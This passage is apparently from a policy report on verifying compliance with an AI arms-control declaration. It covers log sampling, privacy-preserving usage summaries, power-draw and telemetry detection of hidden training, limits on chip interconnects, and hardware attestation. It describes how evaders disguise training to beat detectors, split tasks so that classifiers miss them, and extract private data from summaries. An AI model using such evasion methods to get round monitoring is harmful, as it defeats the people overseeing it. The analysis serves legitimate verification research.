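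A second classifier with the same error rate would reduce the 3,000 false alarms to three if its errors were independent of the first one's. The errors probably would not be independent, because both classifiers would be likely to wrongly flag the same toxicologist's question.

Counting flags by customer should work better. An innocent customer with 10,000 requests would average about ten flags. If 1 per cent of another customer's 10,000 requests were prohibited, that customer would receive about 110, far more than chance could explain. A poisons information centre might receive just as many, but its verified identity would explain them. This method needs the developer's records of who sent each request, and it works less well if a violator spreads its requests over many accounts.

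### Context and its loss

An agent is a model that works on a task in many steps, reading files and calling other programs, known as tools. Its records contain much more evidence of what the model was used for than a single question does. For the route-planning request, the files might include a map of bus stops or of ammunition depots. The tool calls might show whether the agent sent the finished plan to a timetable or to a military message system.

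Ansari found that two providers already authenticate tool calls and agents' records of their work, although neither does so in a form that outsiders can verify. Providers also show some of the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. That reasoning might mention what the model is being used for, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

Context makes lying harder, since a false story has to stay consistent across hundreds of files and steps. Lying is still possible because many tools run on the customer's own computers, so the operator's log contains only what the customer's software sent back, which may be false. Reading the context is also intrusive, as the verifier may have to open a whole folder of a company's files to learn why an agent planned a route.

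When a user splits a task into small requests, each request contains little of this context. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, partly by giving it tasks that each looked innocent in isolation. A classifier that judges requests separately has little chance of recognising such a plan.

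Random sampling makes this problem worse because it separates the pieces. Suppose a prohibited task consists of 20 requests. If the verifier draws 3 million of the 600 billion records, the chance that it draws even two of those 20 is about one in 200 million. It would do better to draw one request at random and then open the rest of the session, or everything the account sent that week. This would restore the context within one account, but the verifier would read far more of each innocent customer's work. It would also still miss any pieces the user had sent to another company's model.

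Grouping conversations can reveal some patterns that are invisible in any one of them. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were writing spam for search engines with the free version of Claude, and Anthropic banned the network. Those conversations were grouped together because the accounts were all doing similar things. But the pieces of a split task may have nothing in common except their purpose, and a tool that sorts by similarity would put them in different groups.

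### Summaries that hide the conversations

Clio is meant to show how people use a model without anyone reading what they wrote. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted help with, and leaves out private details. A second program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard clustering method groups answers with similar numbers. Another model then writes a title and a short description for each group. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes descriptions that still contain private information.

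Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no private information appeared in the final groups. Summarising 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a sample of 3 million would cost less than $1,500 at the same price.

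The accuracy figure applies only to topics. Anthropic warns that nobody has validated Clio in the same way for judgements about a user's emotions or a model's behaviour, and it advises against using Clio's descriptions to measure how common a harm is. Clio's instructions encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly, so a group's title can sound worse than most of the conversations in it. In a treaty inspection, an alarming title would therefore justify further questions but be poor grounds for an accusation.

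Clio can support a claim about M's main uses, such as that most of its work is medical. It is much weaker evidence that no army uses M, because the steps that protect privacy also remove rare uses. If the minimum group size were 50 conversations, a use would need at least 50 conversations in a sample of 250,000, or one in 5,000, to appear. The hidden military user with 0.1 per cent of the traffic would contribute about 250 conversations, enough to form a group, but Clio also drops groups that come from only a few accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* confirms that Clio never analyses the behaviour of a specific customer.

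Anthropic also left business customers out of the studies. The nurse's request reaches M through an application company's API account, and none of the three outside research teams received data from such accounts. A treaty could change this policy. It would also have to change who approves the results, because a rival state could hardly let the operator edit the evidence. Anthropic's staff reviewed every group before the researchers saw it, and in each study they removed or altered fewer than 5 per cent of the groups, mainly those that described how users had got around safeguards.

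Google researchers have built a version with a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that for every possible result

P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

In differential privacy, a smaller ε means stronger protection. Tamkin and colleagues had considered such guarantees difficult to apply to Clio's rich written descriptions. Urania instead builds its summaries from keywords that it selects with added randomness.

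*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes how Google has since used the method to study what people asked its image generator, Nano Banana, to make. Google's analysts could not view the images or the conversations. The paper also reports that evaluators in earlier tests preferred some of Urania's summaries to ones made without the privacy guarantee, so summaries with strong privacy can still be useful.

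Differential privacy limits how reliably a test can detect violations. Suppose ε is 1, so e^ε is about 2.7, and the test raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of logs that contain no violations. Adding one prohibited conversation to such a log can raise the chance of an alarm to at most 0.27 per cent. This limit rises with each further prohibited conversation, but near-certain detection is possible only with seven or more. If the guarantee covered everything an account sent, as it might to protect a person who uses the service every day, it would also hide a single military customer, however many prohibited conversations that customer had.

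### Tests that release only a yes or no

A trusted cluster could instead test the sampled records in readable form and release only a verdict. Baker and colleagues note that the verifier might want to keep its test questions secret so the operator cannot prepare for them. The operator can still protect itself by confirming that the program outputs very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail", and by limiting what the tests may do with the data.

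Harack and colleagues also consider running the checks on the operator's own chips while the model is answering. This could stop a prohibited reply before it reached the user, but it would slow the service and put the verifier's tests on machines the operator controls. Checks in a separate facility can be much more thorough, but they find violations only after they happen.

A yes-or-no answer can still reveal private information, such as whether a particular minister asked M about cancer treatment. The two sides would therefore have to agree on questions about the sample as a whole, for example whether the number of flagged records exceeds a certain limit.

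False alarms become a problem again with such a question, because nobody now reviews the flagged records. In the sample of 3 million, an honest operator would have about 3,000 flagged records, give or take about 55 by chance. A use as rare as one in a million would add only about three real violations, which the test could not distinguish from chance variation.

The classifier could detect the hidden military user with 0.1 per cent of the traffic, provided that user's requests were recognisably military. In a sample of 100,000 records, it would flag about 100 innocent requests, give or take ten, and about 100 military ones. A limit of 150 flags would separate an honest operator, with about 100 flags, from one hiding the military user, with about 200. But if the false-alarm rate on M's traffic were 0.2 per cent instead of the assumed 0.1, an honest operator would also have about 200 flags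 and would fail.

The two sides therefore need to measure the false-alarm rate accurately without reading M's traffic. Anthropic's outside researchers had a similar problem. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. A medical service's traffic would differ from WildChat even more. The best remedy may be for the operator's most willing customers to donate some ordinary records that both sides can read, although volunteers may not be typical.

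### When metadata reveal the text

Judging a text's subject from by-products of the computation would be less intrusive than reading it. Many leading models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which parts of the network consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. Ansari proposes logging which experts each request uses. He expects the patterns to distinguish coding from factual questions, for example, and to show over time what kinds of work a service does. No provider he examined offers such logs, but he thinks they could be ready in two to three years.

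Some evidence suggests that experts specialise by subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) labels the experts in a small open model, OLMoE-1B-7B, by the text they respond to. One responds to legal citations, another to technical terms in medical and laboratory research, and a third to places and political terms connected with conflict and borders. Others respond only to punctuation or line breaks.

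A log that reveals what a text is about can also reveal its wording. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a second model to reconstruct text from the experts that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b selected for each token. They trained it on 100 million tokens of web text and the matching expert selections. Given only the selections for 32-token passages it had not seen, the second model recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens exactly.

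This is less surprising given how much information the choice of experts could carry. The model has 24 layers, and each sends a token to four of 32 experts. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so each layer's choice can carry about 15 bits, and 24 layers can carry about 363. The information from different layers overlaps, and Nuriyev and Kulp put the real total at no more than 206 bits, but identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of about 201,000 takes fewer than 18.

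Nuriyev and Kulp tested only one model on short passages, used the expert choices from all 24 layers, and did not try their decoder on a different model. They also needed examples of text paired with its expert choices, which are easy to produce for an open model but harder to get for a closed one. Replacing some of the choices with random ones made the reconstruction less accurate but did not prevent it. They advise operators to protect logs of expert choices as carefully as the text itself.

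Their finding greatly weakens the privacy case for Ansari's proposal if the log records every token. Daily totals for each expert should reveal much less, but they would also hide a rare use among the ordinary traffic. The logs would also not be very strong evidence against a cheat, since Ansari did not rate them adequate against any of his twelve kinds of adversary. Any analysis of expert choices meant to reveal something about individual requests should run inside the trusted cluster, where it could use the text instead.

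### Who bears the cost in privacy

People confide in chatbots about illness, debt and divorce, so even a random sample contains sensitive material. The Stanford group found that people were delegating work with real consequences in over half of the conversations it studied. This was most common when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. If a nurse pastes a patient's notes into an application, the patient may not know that M has processed them.

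Companies could lose trade secrets. A software company may send M its unpublished source code, and an inspector from a rival state might have an incentive to remember it. When planning its releases, Anthropic treats it as a harm if outsiders can link a recognisable company to a secret activity, such as an unannounced product. Clio's definition of private information also covers small organisations, such as a business with 15 employees.

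A further difficulty is legal privilege, which in many countries protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. A client can lose that protection by letting an outsider see them. A foreign inspector is clearly an outsider, but it is less clear whether a program that reads a memo in a sealed building and releases one bit counts as one, so a treaty would need to state that inspection does not waive privilege. The treaty could also exempt law firms, but that would create an attractive place to hide prohibited work.

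Data-protection law raises a similar question about permission. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection and restricts the use of personal data for purposes other than the one they were collected for. If a hospital sends notes to M for a summary, inspecting them for arms control would be a different purpose. Records in a trusted cluster would still be personal data, so the law would have to authorise the inspection explicitly.

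The regulation does not cover truly anonymous summaries, but the standard for anonymity is demanding. Anthropic assesses its releases against three tests from the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines. The data must not single out one person, match information about the same person held elsewhere, or support a specific conclusion about an individual. Even percentages can fail these tests. If a report on 100 conversations lists 70 per cent as showing low frustration and 29 per cent as medium, a reader can work out that the one remaining conversation showed high frustration.

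The evidence on whether Clio's summaries meet this standard is mixed. In 2026 Anthropic gave the summaries it planned to publish to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to identify someone. They could not, although they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source program. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) got a very different result when they tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations in *CLIOPATRA*. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the person's medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases, and almost every extracted answer was correct. The automated privacy check missed major leaks.

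Anthropic considers such attacks possible but impractical, partly because it publishes the sampling period only after a study has ended. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not rule out their attack and that giving outsiders more access makes an attack more likely. For a treaty, it seems safer to heed their warning, because a declaration would announce its sampling period in advance and the attacker might be an intelligence service with far more resources than a member of the public. The attack also succeeded less often as the number of conversations grew, so large samples would help, but only a formal guarantee such as Urania's would limit the leak regardless of what the attacker knew.

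Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to protect the stored conversations. The operator could keep records for only a few days unless the verifier found a discrepancy, and store them in the customer's country. Large customers could keep their own logs and produce them on request. This would suit a hospital, which already holds the patient's file, and the hashes would prevent it from changing a record later. But a customer with something to hide might discard the record, so the verifier would have to treat missing records as possible violations.

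They also suggest exempting customers with small amounts of data. The verifier would accept these customers' word after checking that a sample of them really had little data. Like a high threshold for identity checks, this could also exempt the hidden military user.

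## Telling training from inference by telemetry and power draw

Reading a log exposes customers' conversations, and the log contains only the work that the operator recorded. A verifier may not need the text to check the declaration's limit on training. Training and inference use chips differently, and workload classification detects this difference in how the chips' power draw changes from moment to moment.

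These methods reveal the type of job but not its user or purpose. Scher and Thiergart expect such measurements to look very similar whether a model is answering questions about sport or about cybersecurity. Researchers designed the tests in this section to find hidden training, so an army that used M only for inference would pass all of them.

### What training adds

Inference consists almost entirely of forward passes, in which data move through the model's layers from input to output. Training also begins with a forward pass, but then a backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to calculate how each weight should change, and an optimizer update changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone.

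A meter can't reveal this factor of three directly, because it doesn't show how many tokens the chips have processed. A cluster that uses three times as much energy as yesterday may have answered three times as many requests. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) also examines how many operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Of 286 set-ups that involved no training, 101 had a ratio within the range typical of training.

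The timing of the power draw is more distinctive. A large training run divides each batch of text among thousands of chips, which calculate together and then pause to exchange results. Power rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange, about once a second. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) draws on profiling studies in which the high-power phase takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle. The swings are large enough to worry grid engineers, and according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes hardware to smooth them, big clusters may shed 80 to 95 per cent of their load in a fraction of a second. Inference usually lacks this steady rhythm because requests arrive irregularly and servers keep adding them to the batch and removing them.

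### Three places for a sensor

Three 2026 studies looked for these signs at different distances from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own telemetry. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the electricity supply to a whole data centre.

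| Sensor | Readings per second | Evidence | Main result | Detection of the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | 1 | 1,404 runs on 9 chip models | 98.2% accuracy | About 43% |
| Probe on one chip's cables | 10 million | 1,610 recordings from one Nvidia H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Meter on the building | 20 | Simulated power data | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% in five minutes, at least 87% in a day |

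The results are not directly comparable because the researchers used different jobs and disguises. For the first two studies, the last column gives the detection rate for a disguise the classifier had not seen.

### Readings from the chip itself

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings a second from each chip, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They covered 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. They gave the readings to a random forest, a program that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees, each applying a series of simple tests to the data. Taking the readings does not slow the chip, and the program has no access to the model's weights or anyone's text.

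The classifier also worked on chip models absent from its training data. Rahman and Tajdari left out one model at a time and tested the classifier on it, and accuracy on undisguised jobs was at least 99.4 per cent for every model. A verifier might therefore not need a new classifier for each generation of Nvidia chips, but the study did not test other manufacturers' chips.

The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training runs and retraining the classifier to catch them. A classifier trained only on undisguised jobs missed one disguise completely. After training on examples of every disguise, it caught them all, but a real evader might invent a new one. A more informative test therefore leaves one family of disguises out of the classifier's training at a time, then tests the classifier on that family. Average accuracy was 95.2 per cent across 18 families. It fell to 92.2 per cent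 when the researchers included two more that they had designed with access to the classifier's inner workings, one of which was the hardest of the 20 to catch. (Gargiulo and Kulp give this average as 98.2 per cent, which is the classifier's accuracy on the whole data set.) A verifier would thus have good reason to keep its classifier secret and retrain it often.

Disguises that involved several chips at once were the easiest to detect, with detection rates of at least 99.6 per cent. This is encouraging, because a run large enough to break the example's limit would need far more than one chip. But the largest tests used only eight chips in one server. Rahman and Tajdari also name services with many simultaneous users as a gap in their data, and the example cluster is supposed to be running such a service.

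Whether a verifier can trust the readings depends on who collects them. If a cloud company monitors a customer, the company controls the software that reads the chip, so the customer cannot easily falsify the readings. An operator that owns its chips controls that software and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari assume that hardware will prevent false reporting, which would require signed telemetry.

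For 49 jobs on a desktop computer, they also measured power at the wall socket with a smart plug, which captured power use that the chip's telemetry did not include. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs, but 180 to 230 watts during some of the disguised jobs.

### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe measures changes in current from the magnetic field around the cables, without relying on the chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised jobs, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the chip briefly draws less power because it is mostly moving numbers to and from memory. The very fast sampling was largely unnecessary, since accuracy was still about 95 per cent with 256 times fewer readings.

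Another 680 recordings contained training under four disguises. The researchers trained the detector on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99 per cent of recordings for three of the four. For the hardest, the detection rate was somewhere between 48 and 88 per cent, a wide range because results varied among the 17 models. Adding a rule that checks for the brief dip of an optimizer update raised the rate to at least 98 per cent. However, Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for this particular disguise, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how the detector would handle a new one. The rule also caused a few false alarms on recordings that they had not used to set it.

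All four disguises cut training speed, by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary training of the same model. In the example, the whole cluster would need 40 to 94 days to exceed the declared limit, instead of about 29. A determined state might accept the delay, but the verifier would have up to three times as long to notice.

The experiment differs from a working data centre in that it used one chip and every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. Its "inference" was also limited to reading prompts, whereas M has to write replies too. The test was demanding in one respect, because reading a prompt is very similar to the forward pass of training. But writing replies, like the optimizer update, depends mainly on memory speed, and the experiment did not test whether the probe would confuse the two.

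Since the verifier owns the probe, the operator cannot replace its readings with false ones. In return, the verifier needs access to the inside of the servers and probably a continuous presence on site. It would not have to fit a probe to every chip. A run that broke the limit within the declared six months would occupy on average at least 1,600 of the 10,000 chips, or 16 per cent. If inspectors placed 20 probes on randomly chosen chips without warning, the chance that at least one was on a chip used for the run would be

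1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.97

Operators may object to such a precise probe because it could expose details of their models. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work that used physical signals from chips to recover models' structure and weights. Telemetry taken once a second exposes much less. A slower probe would probably be a reasonable compromise, since it loses little accuracy.

### A meter for the whole building

A meter on the building's power supply is much less intrusive, but the training signal is harder to find there. Many jobs share the supply, and the signal's frequency drifts because every training step waits for the slowest chip. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

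They divide five minutes of readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame they calculate *L*, which measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, relative to the other frequencies. A program then finds the sequence of frequencies, one per frame, with the highest score:

score = (sum of *L* along the sequence − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames

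Training produces a strong oscillation whose frequency changes slowly, so it gets a high score. Inference produces brief oscillations at many frequencies, and a sequence that jumps between them incurs large penalties. In one illustration, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

With the threshold set for 1 per cent false alarms, the method detected every undisguised run when the drift was moderate and 96 per cent when it was most severe. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected only 23 per cent at a moderate drift. The equipment can be fairly modest, since two readings a second are enough if each averages the power over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second reduced detection to 32 per cent, so a verifier could not rely on the slow readings that utilities collect for billing.

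Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising training, at 46 settings in total. At 43 of those settings, the method still caught at least 95 per cent of runs. The strongest disguise they found hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute periods. It did not slow the chips, but it made the model learn less from each token. In a trial with a very small model, the evader needed 93 per cent more computing power to reach the same quality. It is unclear whether the penalty would be as large for a frontier model.

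All the power data in this study were simulated. The training part uses Ko and Zhu's model, which is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real service. They assume that power drops by about 30 per cent during the exchange of results, much less than the 80 to 95 per cent in *EasyRider*, so the real signal might be stronger. But equipment that smooths the load to protect the grid would weaken the signal at the building's meter, and the verifier would then need a second meter between that equipment and the chips.

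Other jobs with a regular cycle can also look like training. The researchers simulated five loads that trained no model but had a similar cycle, and their classifiers flagged each one at least 97 per cent of the time. One was inference with requests arriving in regular pulses, and another was the cycle of a power controller. An honest operator might therefore trigger an alarm if one of M's customers submitted documents in large, regular batches. The verifier should then start by asking for clarification, as Baker and colleagues propose.

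### What an alarm is worth

Hidden training, like prohibited requests in a log, is presumably rare, so most alarms could again be false. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detects 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flags 3.06 per cent of other jobs. Suppose that one job in a thousand is hidden training. Out of a million jobs, the classifier would flag

1,000 × 0.989 = 989 hidden training jobs

999,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 30,569 honest jobs

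The share of alarms that are real would be

989 ÷ (989 + 30,569) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 per cent. The verifier could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but would then miss more training.

Watching for longer gives the verifier more evidence, but it has to combine that evidence carefully. A day contains 288 five-minute periods. If the verifier raised an alarm whenever any one of them looked suspicious, and each had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, then

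1 − 0.99²⁸⁸ ≈ 0.94

so an honest operator would face an accusation on about 94 per cent of days.

Kimpson and colleagues instead turn each period into a number and multiply the numbers together. They first calculate *p*, roughly the share of honest periods with a score at least as high as the one observed. The period then contributes the factor

*e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*)

A period with a score that only 1 per cent of honest periods reach has a factor of 5, and five in a row give a product of 5⁵, or 3,125. An average honest period, with *p* = 0.5, has a factor of about 0.7, which reduces the product. The verifier raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. If the periods are independent, the chance that an honest operator triggers an alarm is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches.

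Against the strongest disguise, this test caught 44 per cent of simulated runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. Detection would have risen much faster if every five-minute period had been an independent chance to catch the run. But periods from the same run resemble each other, so some runs are consistently harder to catch than others. Nearly all of the 13 per cent still undetected after a day would probably have escaped this test indefinitely.

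If one day in a thousand contains hidden training under the strongest disguise, the longer test would produce 870 real alarms and about 999 false ones over a million days. Nearly half of its alarms would be real, compared with 3 per cent for the single classification. In the example, any run that broke the limit would last at least 29 days, so the verifier could wait a day before raising an alarm.

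### Permitted training and the size of a run

Even an alarm that correctly detected training would not prove that the operator had broken the example declaration, which allows training of up to 10²⁵ operations. The developer of M might well be training small models or adapting M to new tasks. A verifier would then have to find out how large the run was, and power readings are much worse at showing a run's size than at detecting training.

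*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to estimate how much hidden computation a power record can rule out. Because the energy per operation varies with the type of calculation and the data, a power record alone cannot, in the worst case, rule out hidden computation equal to 1.16 times what the machine could do in the declared number format. The strictest additional checks reduced this to 0.059 times. A verifier would therefore need logs or a count of chip-hours to establish the size of a run.

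Scher and Thiergart propose a way to check for a particular declared job. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code to confirm that the cluster was serving the declared model in its normal configuration. While they had access, they would record the chips' power draw and data traffic as a signature. Later, they could check whether new readings matched the signature without seeing the code again. An evader would have to imitate that specific job, which should be harder than imitating inference in general.

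The temporary access is a serious drawback, because inspectors could learn trade or military secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site temporarily, with limited contact with their own country. They would also need access again whenever the operator introduced a new kind of job. Efficiency measures could change the signature too. In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) lowered chips' clock frequencies and cut their energy use by up to 28 per cent in one kind of training, mostly with little loss of speed. An honest operator that did the same could stop matching its own signature.

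### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that consists largely of inference. A model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and an update makes the model more likely to produce the better ones. Sharma and colleagues describe three ways to organise this. The same chips can alternate between writing answers and training, two groups of chips can take turns, or both groups can work at once, with the training group using slightly older answers.

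*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the energy used to train Olmo 3, an open model whose larger version has 32 billion parameters. In the final stages of training the reasoning version, generating answers accounted for 87 per cent of the energy used. The chips that generated the answers drew about 600 watts each, and the paper calls this work "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". The chips that did the training drew only 130 to 220 watts, because they spent about three-quarters of the time waiting for answers.

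A sensor on one of the chips generating text could correctly report inference even though the chip was part of a training run. The training chips might also be hard to recognise, since they drew less power than the chips generating text and were mostly idle. None of the three detection studies lists reinforcement learning among the jobs it tested. Rahman and Tajdari's training runs covered ordinary training and the adaptation of existing models, as did Gargiulo and Kulp's. Kimpson and colleagues designed their method for training in which all the chips work in step, and it may not work when text generation and training overlap.

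A verifier that could recognise only the earlier training of Olmo 3's larger reasoning model would still have found most of the work, since that training used 1,515 megawatt-hours and the final stages about 98. Morrison and colleagues expect the cost of the later stages to grow quickly. A declaration that limits training should therefore specify whether answers the model generates for reinforcement learning count towards the limit. If they do, the verifier will need logs as well as sensors to tell whether answers went to customers or back into training.

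### Limiting the connections between chips

A verifier could try to make training impractical instead of detecting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into pods of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The chips in a pod could run a large model together, but the pods could not easily combine for a large training run.

This works because training has to move much more data than text inference. In ordinary training across several pods, each pod sends out its proposed changes to all the weights after every batch and receives the average of everyone's changes. Scher and Thiergart use Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, as their example. At two bytes per parameter and 6.2 seconds per batch, each pod would have to send

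405 billion × 2 ÷ 6.2 ≈ 131 billion bytes a second

and receive as much. For inference, they estimate that a pod reads about 40,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, this is 85,000 bytes a second, or about 1.5 million times less.

Newer methods let distant groups of chips train together while exchanging much less data. Scher and Thiergart allow for a 10,000-fold reduction, to 13.1 million bytes a second. They suggest a limit of one megabit (125,000 bytes) a second in each direction, which would make even this kind of training about 100 times slower. Loading the Llama model into a pod at that speed would take about 75 days, so the operator would need permission to use a fast connection periodically, perhaps every 48 hours.

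The proposed limit already looks too tight for some services. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, the rate used earlier for the example cluster, a pod of 128 chips would produce

128 × 2,000 × 17 ≈ 4.4 million bits a second

or more than four times the limit, even without the packaging that normally surrounds each token. The operator could compress the text, or the verifier could raise the limit to five megabits, which would slow training by a factor of about 20 instead of 100. Methods of distributed training are also still improving. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports experiments over links of 100 and 200 megabits a second, in which the researchers had to trade some quality in the model for busier chips. Those links are still much faster than the proposed limit, but the verifier would have to review the limit regularly.

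Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could implement such limits within two years, mostly with existing equipment. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code or text, which would help protect privacy. They would also have to ensure that the pods had no hidden connections, for instance by enclosing each in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Services that generate images or video might need exemptions and closer supervision, because their output is much larger than text.

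The limits would be least effective against reinforcement learning, in which the pods would spend most of their time generating answers. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that slow connections between pods might not slow training much if producing training data came to account for most of its cost.

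## Reports signed by the hardware itself

With power meters and slow cables, the verifier has to infer a chip's work from outside. The chip has the code and the data, so a report from the chip itself could show whether a busy cluster is serving M or training its successor. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method they reviewed. But the chip sits in the operator's building and comes from a company, and often a country, that one side may distrust.

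### From a factory key to a signed report

Attestation starts in the factory, where the maker gives each chip a private key, a secret number that should never leave the hardware. The chip signs messages with this key. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. The maker also signs a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.

When a server starts, it loads its software in stages. In a procedure called measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next one before starting it. The chip combines these hashes in a register that software can add to but not overwrite:

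R₁ = H(R₀, m₁)

R₂ = H(R₁, m₂)

R₃ = H(R₂, m₃)

Here H is the hash formula, R₀ is a fixed starting value, and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the hashes of the chip's built-in software (its firmware), the operating system and the program that serves M. Changing one character in any of these three pieces of software, or loading them in a different order, changes R₃.

Measured boot records whatever software starts, while secure boot, a stricter feature, blocks software without an approved signature. The chip's vendor normally gives this approval, but Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer that authority to a verifier by cancelling the vendor's keys.

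To get a report, the verifier sends the chip a new random number, known as a nonce. The chip signs the nonce together with R₃, so the operator cannot reuse an old report. The verifier checks the signature with the chip's public key and the certificate with the maker's public key, and confirms that the maker has not revoked either key. It then compares R₃ with the value it expects.

Someone has to compute that expected value from an approved copy of the software. A cloud customer usually gets it from the maker or the software's publisher, but a verifier may trust neither. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier and the operator compute it together, by simulating a correct start-up in a protected environment that keeps the operator's code private. They would have to repeat this after every software update.

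The reports themselves take up little storage. If each of the 10,000 chips in the example sent one every hour for the 181 days of the declaration, the verifier would receive about 43 million reports. At an assumed 5 kilobytes each, they would total roughly 220 gigabytes, a small part of one hard drive.

### What a valid report proves

A valid report shows that particular software started on a chip with a particular key. If the serving program also hashes the weights it loads, the report can identify the model as M. The report contains nothing about the nurse or her question, which is good for her privacy, but a chip serving an army would therefore produce the same report as one serving a hospital.

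The proof also doesn't cover the first program to run, because no earlier program measures it. The maker often stores this program permanently in the chip, and a fault in it could affect every later measurement. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors may have to examine the memory holding it under a microscope.

Another gap is time, since R₃ describes how the chip started and the operator might restart it with different software an hour later. Baker and colleagues list several remedies, including a hardware counter that records any time spent without the approved software. The verifier could also request reports at unpredictable moments and require quick answers. If the requests arrive at random, once an hour on average, the chance that at least one falls within a period of *t* hours is

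1 − e^(−t)

The chance of catching a site that runs without the approved software is about 15 per cent if it does so for ten minutes and 99.9 per cent if it does so for seven hours. Training that broke the example's limit would take weeks, so even occasional requests would be enough to catch it. However, a site might be unable to answer the requests if the two sides had cut it off from outside networks for security.

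### Which services offer attested inference

A trusted execution environment adds secrecy to attestation. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory with a key that stays inside the processor, so the machine's owner can switch the program off but should not be able to read or change it. A customer can ask for a report, check it, and then encrypt a request so that only the attested program can open it. The nurse's application could withhold a patient's notes until it had a valid report from M's server.

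Some organisations already use this arrangement. Since 2024, iPhones using Apple's Private Cloud Compute service have sent requests only to servers that can attest to running software Apple has published for inspection. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used protected hardware to test a model confidentially with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

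The large commercial model services are further behind. By May 2026, none of the four that Ansari examined offered this protection through its ordinary interface. Google came closest. It runs an attestation service and lets customers use protected machines in its Workbench development environment, but it did not give requests to its Gemini models the same protection. Amazon's protected environment covered work on a server's main processor, but its model service, Bedrock, did not use it for inference. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no confidential inference.

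Nvidia already documents the necessary features for its H100 and B200 chips. Ansari therefore blames the gap on companies' product decisions. He considers twelve combinations of attacker skill and role, and rates attested inference as adequate against two, partly effective against six, inadequate against one and not applicable to the other three. He gives most forms of monitoring lower scores, but the two adequate cases do not include a highly capable state running its own servers.

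### Certificates for each job

An ordinary attestation report covers the software, but a verifier also wants to know which jobs the software ran. Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates, signed records of how a chip produced each result.

When loading a job, the operator would state in a fixed format whether it is training or inference. The operator would also list the memory locations or data packets that hold the model's weights, the training data and the users' requests. For the nurse's summary, the entry might list "inference", the blocks of memory containing M and the packets containing her request.

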